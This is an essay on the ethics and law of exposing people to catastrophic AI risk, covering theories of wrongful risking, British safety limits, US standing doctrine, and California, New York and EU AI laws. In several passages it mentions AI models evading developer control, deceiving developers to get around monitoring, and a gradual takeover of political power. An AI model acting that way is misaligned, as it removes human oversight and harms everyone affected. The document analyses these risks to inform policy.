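Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, argues that risking someone's death is wrong, even when nobody dies, because killing is wrong. When asked why the shooter shouldn't have done it, people say he could have killed somebody, which fits this account. The account also explains why risking a death is worse than risking a bruise. And it covers dangers that exist only in the risk-taker's mind, such as when Beth tries to kill Adam with a cartridge that turns out to be blank.

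If risk can be a harm at all, whether releasing an AI model harmed anyone probably depends on whether the model was really dangerous, but whether the company acted wrongly depends on what it had reason to believe. If its own evidence pointed to a 10% chance of catastrophe, learning later that the model was harmless would not excuse the decision to release it, just as the blank does not excuse Beth.

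Maheshwari, though, holds that the wrongness of killing gives us only a reason against risking a death, and that other reasons can outweigh it. She accepts that driving to work is usually fine, but it is hard to say what separates driving from Russian roulette.

### The paralysis objection

In 1974 Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. If every chance counts, ordinary life becomes impossible. Smith's example is a man who makes toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills his neighbor. Sven Ove Hansson's *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if everyone had to agree to every risk, any resident could stop anyone else from driving in town. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) thinks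 the problem "seems fatal" to a right against risk unless someone can say how large a risk must be to count.

The obvious fix is a threshold, so that people have a right only against fairly large risks. Nozick doubted this would work, because people who believe in rights think that stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, and it is hard to see why small risks should be different from small thefts.

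Smith adds two cases. In the first, the threshold is one in 500,000, and a man picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. He spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeper and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing the sleeper is one in 600,000, so the man violates no right, yet he seems to deserve punishment. In the second, which comes from McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbor, who then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, where a million people downstream each have a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those figures, using the river violates nobody's rights, although the chance that somebody gets hurt is nearly two in three.

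Dividing a threat of extinction among eight billion people like this cannot make it look small. Everyone would die together, so each person's chance of being killed equals the chance that the disaster happens.

McCarthy does without a threshold. He thinks every risk, however small, infringes a right, but that people may infringe rights when they have good enough reasons. If you suddenly need a drug to survive, you may take some of mine without asking, even though it belongs to me. But making toast also puts my neighbor at a slight risk of fire. If my wish for toast can outweigh my neighbor's right, the right carries little weight, a problem philosophers call the cheapening of rights.

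Thomson and McCarthy also suggested that intention separates roulette from toast, since the roulette player wants to put someone at risk. That would help AI developers, who don't want to endanger anybody. But suppose a man's toaster is broken and somebody offers him a slice of toast if he plays roulette with one of the 100,000 revolvers. He only wants the toast, and Smith thinks he is hardly any better than a man who plays for the thrill. AI developers can still argue that they offer the world a greater benefit than toast, but that defense depends on the benefit, not on their intentions.

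Smith's own solution is to distinguish how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A deadly fire would mean something had gone wrong with the toaster or the kitchen, whereas a revolver that fires when the loaded chamber comes up is working normally. It's unclear which an AI catastrophe would resemble. Skeptics think it would take a bizarre chain of failures. People who worry about AI tend to think current training methods could produce a model with dangerous aims without anyone making an unusual mistake.

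The paralysis problem also appears in arguments for building advanced AI. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people with a deontological ethics, in which some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, could hardly oppose building it without hypocrisy, because they drive to work, which might kill a pedestrian, and talk to people who might catch their flu. These examples show that they can't object to every risk, but they can consistently drive to work and object to roulette. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation*, raises a more serious worry about attempts to replace the weighing of total harms and benefits. She concludes that many of the proposed principles amount to such weighing under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to everyday risks.

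### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson accepts that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but he thinks others may override it as part of a fair exchange. If I may endanger you somewhat by driving, you may do the same to me. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so someone without a car might accept the danger from trucks because they bring her food. The arrangement has to be equitable and benefit the person put at risk. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person fails this test because the sleeper gets nothing in return.

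AI developers share the risk of extinction. Sam Altman would die along with everyone else, whereas a factory owner can live upwind of his own chimney. But few people could expose Altman to a comparable danger in return, so a fair exchange would have to give them mostly benefits. A subsistence farmer who never uses AI has the same chance of dying in an extinction as an investor in OpenAI. On Hansson's criterion, the investor's profits don't make up for the farmer's risk. The farmer herself has to benefit on balance, perhaps through new medicines that reach her village.

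### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon think an act is right only if we can justify it to every individual. They don't let small complaints add up, so they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. Johann Frick extended this approach to risk. His view, ex ante contractualism, holds that a person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome.

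Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralyzed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Rüger supposes that for Ann, one of the children, full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to her and the second 9.99. The same is true for every other child, so Frick would choose the second. Whatever happened, the doctors could say that they had done what was best for each child, given what they knew. If they knew beforehand which 1,000 children would die, they couldn't say that to those children, and Frick would reject the second vaccine.

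Rüger objects that Frick's view permits deaths we can predict, as long as we don't know whose they will be. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them weaker than the rest. You must choose whether he shoots at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones. The strong glass would stop the bullets but crack and disfigure the 25 people behind it, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 instead of 10. If you can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Letting the villain shoot at the weak box then has an expected value of about 9.62 for each hostage, compared with 9.52 for the alternative, so Frick's view favors letting someone die. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the glass is transparent.

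The hostages might disagree with Rüger. If they thought only of their own prospects and accepted his numbers, each would choose the small chance of death, and it isn't obvious that an outsider should overrule them all. Rüger's position is stronger if nobody has asked them.

Another objection to Frick's view, made in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that it fails to secure compensation for the people who lose, though after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people end up suffering and the risks they live under.

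Frick's test would require an AI company to show that a release improves every person's prospects, including those of a healthy 20-year-old with decades to lose. But the test does not account for whether people would all die together. A 10% chance that everyone dies gives each person the same odds of dying as a lottery that is certain to kill a tenth of humanity. Many people would think the risk to everyone is worse, partly because it could also prevent all future generations from existing.

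### Unchecked power

In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tires of self-driving cars that Google was testing there. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a Mr. O'Polka, whose wife complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, think she identified what was wrong with the tests. They draw on republican political philosophy, in which being free means not living at somebody else's mercy. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Similarly, a company dominates people if it can endanger them at will and with impunity, and they have no real way to avoid or contest the danger. Companies had moved their tests to Arizona to escape stricter rules in states like California, and no law required them to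 consult the residents.

Catastrophic AI risk fits this description even better, because nobody could escape extinction by moving, whereas the O'Polkas could have left Chandler with some difficulty. Outside checks also offer less protection when they depend on a company's goodwill. Anthropic never used its power to redact METR's review, but it still had that power, just as a kind master can give harsh orders even if he never does. Governments can also restrain AI companies, so the companies' power isn't completely unchecked, and Maheshwari and Nyholm treat domination as a matter of degree.

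One objection is that a person who throws a frisbee in a crowded park also endangers others without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination is only one reason against an act, and that the benefits of frisbee can outweigh it. They also admit that their account doesn't naturally cover babies or animals, but allow that exposing them to risk may be wrong for other reasons.

The account gives better guidance on who should decide about a risk than on how much risk is too much. If voters approved a 10% chance of extinction, children and foreigners would still have a strong complaint. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest adding their condition to Hansson's, so that a risk is acceptable only if it is to each person's advantage and does not involve domination. This combination seems more plausible than either condition alone.

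It also matters who makes the decision now. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, claims that many people in AI development lean toward utilitarianism, which aims to maximize total wellbeing, and that their moral views are far from representative of the public's. If so, a developer may sincerely judge a gamble worthwhile when most people who would have to take it would disagree.

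### Comparing the odds with British safety limits

These theories don't settle how large a risk may be, but safety regulators often have to. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets a limit of a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society. HSE would normally rule out any higher risk "whatever the level of benefits". It regards a chance below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided that it is properly assessed and kept as low as reasonably practicable.

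The limits are annual, so the comparison with AI depends on how long the danger lasts. With 8.2 billion people alive, the figures are:

| Chance of extinction | Each person's odds of death | Expected deaths | If the whole risk falls in one year | If it is spread evenly over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 820 million | 1,000 times the limit | About 105 times the limit |
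| 1% | 1 in 100 | 82 million | 100 times the limit | About 10 times the limit |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | At the limit | A tenth of the limit |

A 10% chance is the risk in one round of Russian roulette with ten chambers instead of six. If Evan Hubinger's warning of a more than 10% chance within a decade is right, everyone faces an annual risk more than 100 times HSE's limit. Even 1% over a decade is about ten times the limit. At 0.01% over a decade, the risk would be tolerable by HSE's standard but still ten times too large to count as broadly acceptable, so a company would have to take every reasonably practicable precaution.

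HSE sets another limit, of one in 5,000 per year, for accidents at major industrial sites that could kill 50 or more people. A 0.01% chance of extinction would meet that limit even if the whole risk fell in one year. But extinction would kill 164 million times as many people as an accident with 50 deaths. If the limit shrank in proportion, the chance of extinction would have to be below one in 820 billion per year. Nobody could show that an AI model met that standard, which suggests that we shouldn't extend a rule for industrial sites to extinction.

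HSE calls its figures guidelines and says that they rarely decide a case. Using them also requires an estimate of the risk, and many skeptics deny that anyone can make one for AI. The comparison still shows that someone who calls a 1% chance of extinction tolerable is using a much looser standard than HSE does, though it isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

Companies also release many models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, a figure he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

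### Surgery or roulette

Developers' best reply is that people are already in danger and AI could save many of them. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more through uses such as heating and life support. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines the threat of extinction under the human right to life, but notes that AI can also help protect that right by improving health.

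Aaronson accepts a 2% risk because other dangers might wipe us out if we don't build advanced AI. A contributor to *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* replies that literal extinction from anything else seems vanishingly unlikely for the foreseeable future. If that is right, the main reason to take the risk has to be that advanced AI could save people who would otherwise die of ordinary causes.

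Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes that case. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, not to Russian roulette, and in his models even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A much simpler calculation shows how. Suppose success would give everyone 120 more years of life and failure would kill everyone at once. An 80-year-old who otherwise has eight years left would gain on average if the chance of failure was below 93%. A 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain only if it was below 50%. At 60%, the 80-year-old would want to go ahead, but the 20-year-old would have a strong complaint, as would anyone who couldn't expect to receive the life-extending treatments.

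Patients can also wait for a safer operation. If delaying AI by ten years cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 1%, it would prevent 738 million expected deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years, so waiting would be better even if AI could have prevented all of those deaths. But if the delay cut the risk only to 9%, it would prevent 82 million expected deaths, and AI would need to prevent only about one in seven of the deaths in those ten years for going ahead to be better. The argument for speed therefore depends heavily on how much safer a delay would make AI.

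Surgeons also ask for their patients' consent before operating. In the online discussion of his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that the paper's perspective, which considers only the interests of existing people, is the correct one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent.

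Häggström recognizes that giving each person a veto would be impractical. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. If only Americans voted, most of the people at risk would still have no say. But more of them would have a say than do now, since, as Häggström points out, Altman has asked few or perhaps none of them for consent.

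A right against risk also affects who bears the burden of proof. Developers who override other people's rights owe those people a justification, and the fact that nobody has shown the technology to be dangerous isn't one. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the precautionary principle. Its argument requires people who want to build advanced AI to show that the risks are manageable, but it doesn't require a ban.

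## When the law treats a risk as an injury

Beth could go to jail for driving home drunk even though she never touched Adam, but Adam couldn't win damages from her. Prosecutors and plaintiffs have to prove different things about the same drive, so "no injury yet" can defeat a lawsuit and be irrelevant to a prosecution.

Some words in the AI debate, such as "hypothetical", are also legal terms. Anyone who sues in a US federal court needs standing, the right to bring the case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021), the plaintiff must have a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is imminent. The defendant must probably have caused it, and a court must be able to remedy it. The Supreme Court has long contrasted such injuries with "conjectural or hypothetical" ones. A lawyer who calls a harm hypothetical may therefore mean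 only that a judge would dismiss the suit, which is little evidence of how dangerous the risk is.

### The credit reports nobody sent

In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after a credit check from the agency TransUnion wrongly suggested that he was on a government list of suspected terrorists. His name resembled names on the list. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received letters from TransUnion about possible matches. The jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages, which people can collect without proving a loss, and $6,353.08 to punish the company. The total was more than $60 million (Solove and Citron, 2021, *Standing and Privacy Harms*), which an appeals court later cut to $40 million.

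In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that most of these people could not sue. The Court let 1,853 of them sue because TransUnion had sent the false alerts about them to businesses, and falsely labeling someone a potential terrorist resembles defamation, an injury courts have recognized for centuries. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but TransUnion hadn't sent it to anyone in the period at issue.

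The 6,332 plaintiffs had argued that the alerts put them at risk, since a lender might ask for their reports at any time. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that, in a suit for damages, "the mere risk of future harm, standing alone, cannot qualify as a concrete harm". *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power* (Beske, 2026) recounts Kavanaugh's example of a woman who meets a reckless driver on her way home from work. If she gets home safely, that is "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit". Kavanaugh added that the plaintiffs would have lost even if risk did count, because they hadn't shown that TransUnion was likely to send out their reports.

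In federal court, an imminent and substantial risk can justify an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2021). It can also lead to damages if the harm occurs, or if exposure to the risk causes a separate concrete harm.

Kavanaugh's reasoning is close to that of the philosophers who deny that a pure risk is a harm. Justice Thomas, who wrote the main dissent, was closer to those who think a risk can wrong people without harming them. He argued that courts had traditionally let people sue over a violation of their own rights, such as a trespass on their land, even if they had lost nothing. Earlier that term, the Court had ruled 8–1 that a student stopped by campus police from handing out religious leaflets could sue without evidence of damage. Beske finds it hard to see why suing over a right created by Congress should require more proof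 of harm than the student's case did.

She also points out that Kavanaugh's example works because the woman knows how her drive ended. Someone who breathes benzene, an industrial chemical linked to leukemia, may not know for decades whether they have escaped harm. For as long as people use it, an AI model that might be dangerous is more like benzene than like the reckless driver, because even after a month without harm, the next month is uncertain.

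*TransUnion* also limits what legislators can do about risks. To prevent identity theft, Congress in 2003 barred shops from printing more than the last five digits of a card number on a receipt and let customers sue for up to $1,000. Since *TransUnion*, according to Beske, nearly every court has held that a customer with an illegal receipt has no injury. Regulators could still enforce the rule, but they rarely see receipts. State courts don't have to follow the federal test, although more of them are adopting something like it. A plaintiff who gets into state court may still lose there. Duane Morris' *Data Breach Class Action Review* (2024) describes a data breach case under Arizona law in which the court held that a threat of future harm is not by itself an injury for negligence.

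### Paying for precautions

People often spend money to avoid a risk, and that money is a real loss. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a federal surveillance law because they feared the government would intercept their calls with foreign clients and sources. Some had flown abroad to talk in person instead. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing to sue, because the interception they feared was not "certainly impending" and their claim relied on a chain of guesses about what officials and judges would do.

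Paying for the airfares didn't give the plaintiffs standing. A later appeals court opinion on FindLaw, in a case involving driver's-license numbers, repeats the rule that people "cannot manufacture standing merely by inflicting harm on themselves" out of fear of a hypothetical harm. Under that rule, a person who gave up a career or moved to New Zealand because of AI risk probably couldn't recover the loss from OpenAI, although it would be an ordinary harm in the philosophers' sense.

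The line between a reasonable precaution and a self-inflicted loss is unclear. The Second Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court in New York, let a woman sue her former employer after hackers obtained her name and Social Security number. It accepted the risk of future harm as an injury. Thieves had already targeted her data, so the harm she feared depended on fewer further events than the harm in *Clapper*.

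State courts are split over a similar request, that a polluter pay for medical checkups. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), residents of a New Jersey town sued because its landfill had contaminated their wells. The state's Supreme Court refused to compensate them for their higher chance of disease, which nobody had been able to quantify, but restored an award of about $8.2 million for annual medical tests. In *Henry v. Dow Chemical* (2005), Michigan's highest court refused to make Dow pay for monitoring people who lived near dioxin pollution, because they had no present physical injury.

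Michael Buckley had worked among asbestos dust for three years. He had no symptoms, but his experts put his added risk of dying from the exposure at between 1% and 5%. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused him a lump sum for medical checkups under a federal law for railroad workers. The Court worried that tens of millions of people might have similar claims, and that paying them could use up money that sick people would need.

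The New Jersey approach is a clever compromise, because the residents need the tests now, whether or not they ever get cancer. It might also suit some AI risks. If a company leaked a model that could help people design viruses, health agencies might spend heavily on monitoring for new diseases, and they could ask the company to pay without showing that anyone was sick. No court appears to have considered such a claim. The approach would not help with a loss of human control, because there is no equivalent of medical testing for that risk.

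### Punishing the risk

Criminal law can punish someone for creating a risk even if no one is injured. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, includes an offense called reckless endangerment. Under section 211.2, a person commits it by recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". The section presumes both danger and recklessness when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, whether or not they believed it was loaded. The offense would cover the woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate, and probably also a person whose cartridge turns out to be a blank.

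Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Because the risk must be unjustifiable, a defendant can argue that the benefits were worth it, and AI developers could compare their work to surgery in court as they do elsewhere. The defendant must also have been aware of the risk. An executive who wrote down a 10% chance of catastrophe and released the model anyway would have given prosecutors their best evidence, and would be easier to convict than one who carefully avoided asking about the risk. Nobody appears to have prosecuted a developer on this theory, but doing so might discourage companies from studying their own risks.

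Regulators can avoid that problem by requiring companies to look for dangers. Beske describes how Congress began passing laws on air pollution, workplaces and toxic chemicals around 1970 because the victims of slow poisons could rarely win in court. The Clean Air Act let officials restrict fuel additives that would "endanger" public health. A federal appeals court explained in 1976 that "when one is endangered, harm is threatened; no actual injury need ever occur".

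But even regulators may need to show that a risk is significant. In 1978 officials cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air to one part per million because they assumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless clearly proven to be. The new limit would have required $266 million in investment, plus running costs. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1980 because the officials hadn't first found that the existing risk was significant. Justice Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer from a glass of chlorinated water clearly wasn't significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might be. The company in the earlier example puts the risk of catastrophe between 0.1% and 20%, and even the bottom of that range is one in a thousand.

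### The danger that triggers AI duties

California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), as the law is formally called, defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. More than $1 billion in property damage also counts. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

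- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to use the same definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

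Under SB 53, large AI developers in California have duties based on risk, even if nobody has been hurt. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of how risky their internal use of their models is, normally every three months, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The state can't use the law to stop a release.

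The definition specifies how bad the harm must be but not how likely. "Material" could mean one in a thousand or one in ten. A developer who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a million might reasonably conclude there is nothing to report, while another developer with the same model might report the risk.

The single-incident rule excludes harm spread across many smaller incidents. Suppose a model contributes to 1,000 separate accidents that each kill ten people. It has helped kill 10,000 people, but no single accident comes near the threshold of 50. The threshold also puts 51 deaths in the same category as human extinction. A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the number was open to negotiation.

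A less obvious gap is that SB 53 lists evading human control as a cause of harm, but doesn't count it as a catastrophic risk unless it could lead to deaths, injuries or property damage. If AI systems permanently took political power from people without any of these, that would still be a catastrophe in the sense used here, and perhaps the one AI researchers fear most after extinction. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law also focuses less on more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Other laws may cover those, but few concern a bloodless takeover.

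The rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, from the insurance publisher IRMI, lists what New York will treat as a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if it hurts nobody, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody physically, would probably qualify only if the models had also deceived OpenAI. New York's attorney general will enforce the act, and individuals won't be able to sue under it.

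The European Union's AI Act uses a much wider definition. A "systemic risk" is one specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". The effects must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and a peaceful loss of human control would be easier to fit under "society as a whole" than under California's definition. But the EU's wording is vague, because almost any popular technology affects society.

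The EU AI Act's reporting rule, by contrast, depends on harm. Developers must report a "serious incident", which the act defines as a malfunction that leads to harm such as a death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights. A near miss could therefore show that a systemic risk is real without clearly having to be reported. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also points out that the definition covers AI systems but not the underlying models, even though the models' developers have to do the reporting.

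### Anthropic's test of imminence

Much can depend on whether a law requires a risk to be imminent. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, the same thresholds as California's, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

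Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to get a model blocked. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

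Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, and he compared the procedure to emergency orders over workplace and chemical dangers. He agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, and that Anthropic would revise the wording that overrides state laws.

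It is reasonable to ask for more proof before banning a product than before requiring a report on it, but the word "imminent" is a problem. It concerns when a harm will happen, whereas a regulator deciding about a release needs to know whether anyone can still prevent the harm afterwards. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe within three years, and nobody can recall it once people have copied it. The danger isn't imminent on release day in the everyday sense, but a court may be unable to do anything about it after that day.

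Cimino's comparison with workplace safety suggests a better test. Federal workplace law defines an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before inspectors could remove it by their normal procedures. Applied to AI, the second part of this definition would cover a distant harm if later enforcement could not prevent it. Mowshowitz wants to go further and let officials block a model before arguing the case in court. He notes that a judge can already issue a temporary order against a dangerous workplace without first notifying the employer, and he thinks AI mistakes may be much harder to undo.

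The draft would preserve state liability law, which Cimino cited in its favor. But state courts mostly award damages after somebody has been hurt, and proving which company caused a harm is also difficult. If a dangerous model's risk wasn't yet imminent, it could therefore be too early either to use the blocking power or to sue. Hashim adds that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

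### Reasons to wait for an injury

Requiring a concrete injury limits the power of judges. Howe's *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* summarizes Kavanaugh's argument that courts may resolve only real disputes, and that other decisions about how to enforce the law belong to the executive branch. A lawsuit over the risk of AI catastrophe would strain this limit, because everyone faces the same danger and no plaintiff has a special stake in it. A judge who accepted such a case would be making national AI policy from the evidence that two parties brought.

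Justice Kagan, who also dissented in *TransUnion*, thought the Court had increased its own power by overruling Congress about who could sue. Her objection is strong where legislators have created a right to sue over a risk. It has less force for AI, since New York's legislators chose not to let individuals sue under the RAISE Act.

People also need fair notice of what could get them punished. A driver who hits someone knows there has been an injury, but nobody can say exactly when a risk becomes "substantial" or "material". A law that named the tests a model must pass would be easier for companies to obey. Vague rules also make it easier for officials to punish companies they dislike, which is part of Cimino's case for a demanding court standard.

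Damages for conjectural harm could also be very large. The law under which Ramirez sued allows at least $100 per person in statutory damages. If Congress applied that minimum to an AI release that endangered every American, damages would total about $34 billion, even if the model turned out to be harmless. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), which opposes new rights to sue over AI, argues that only people who have been injured should be able to bring private lawsuits. Legislators could limit the cost by setting smaller sums or leaving enforcement to public agencies.

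For ordinary harms, compensating people only after they are injured may have few disadvantages. Suppose a company exposes 10,000 people to a 1% chance of losing $50,000 each. It could pay everyone $500 now, or pay about 100 victims $50,000 each later. Either way the total is around $5 million, but paying later sends the money to the people who need it. If courts reliably made the company pay, it would have the same reason to be careful in both cases.

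That calculation assumes the company can afford the damages and the victims can sue. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion in damage could pay at most a tenth of it, and after human extinction it would pay nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit would make it take too little care. Courts can reasonably refuse to compensate Adam for a drive that missed him, since the police can still stop Beth, but for the worst AI risks somebody needs the power to act before the injury.

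## Who the victims of a future AI catastrophe would be

The judges in *TransUnion* had a list of the people affected and could sort it into those the company had injured and those it hadn't. Nobody has a list like that for an AI catastrophe, and people tend to imagine its victims as unidentified and somewhere in the future. That description lumps together people in very different positions:

- people alive today whom nobody can pick out yet, such as whoever would die in an epidemic of an AI-designed virus
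- people who aren't born yet but will exist whatever AI companies do
- people who will exist only because of what AI companies do
- people who would have been born if humanity had survived, but never will be

A company can harm people alive today without knowing who they are. A man who leaves a bomb in a train station murders the people it kills, and it is no defense that he didn't know who they would be.

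A person can harm someone not yet born. Derek Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unhurt, so he would have harmed her even though she didn't exist when he left it there. An AI company that lost track of a copy of a dangerous model could harm a child born years later in the same way.

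Parfit's example assumes that the same child would have been born either way. That is often false, because a couple who conceive a month later will have a different child. Parfit asked how many of us could say that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways or cars. Advanced AI would presumably change where people work and whom they marry, so after a century or two hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. This makes it much harder to say how a company that builds AI harms those people.

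### The non-identity problem

In Parfit's best-known example, a community must choose between conserving and depleting its resources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, depletion makes the quality of life "slightly higher" for about two centuries and much lower for a long time afterwards. The people who live in that worse period still have lives worth living. They would never have existed under conservation, because the policy changed who met whom and when, so none of them can complain that depletion left them worse off.

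Depletion seems wrong. But many people also think an act is wrong only if it is bad for someone, and it is hard to find anyone for whom depletion was bad. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Gardner (2014) compares two children with equally poor health. Someone caused Alex's poor health, and he would otherwise have been healthier. Billy's mother selected for poor health when she chose which embryo to implant. Had she chosen differently, another child would have been born instead of Billy, or none. If harming people means making them worse off than they would have been, someone harmed Alex but nobody harmed Billy.

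Suppose governments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, and for a century everyone gets richer. By 2200 people have no say in how the world is run and no way to get it back. A woman born that year lives in comfort and would never have been born without the handover, so a developer could argue that she isn't a victim. This would be a denial of the victim, but a far more respectable one than a thief's, because it rests on a puzzle philosophers have worked on for decades.

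One common reply is that there is no victim, but an act can be wrong without being bad for anyone. On this view, a world in which the people of 2200 govern themselves is better than one in which different people don't, and that is enough reason to choose it. Its defenders then have to explain what makes one world better than another. If the answer is total wellbeing, an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), Parfit tried to avoid that result by giving more weight to large benefits for individuals than to tiny benefits spread across a vast population.

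Other philosophers try to identify a victim. Some say that an act harms people if it puts them in a bad condition, even if they wouldn't otherwise have existed and so aren't worse off. But every child falls ill at some point, so this view might imply that parents harm their children merely by having them.

The philosopher Caspar Hare has a more promising idea. He says that what matters is sometimes what would have happened to the person in your position, rather than to you, even if that person never exists. The woman in 2200 could then complain that the citizens of 2200 would otherwise have been free. We sometimes talk this way, as when we say that a transport minister who makes cars safer has helped the crash victims of 2050, without asking whether the same people would have been on the road. But it is still odd for the woman to have a personal grievance because a stranger who never lived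 would have had a better life.

Another reply to the non-identity problem, listed in a 2021 version of the Stanford entry, is that the problem rests on a mistake about probabilities. Before anyone chooses between depletion and conservation, each possible person has a minuscule chance of being born under either policy, and would have a better life under conservation. This reply is good ex ante but less convincing ex post, when the person is alive and knows which policy led to her birth.

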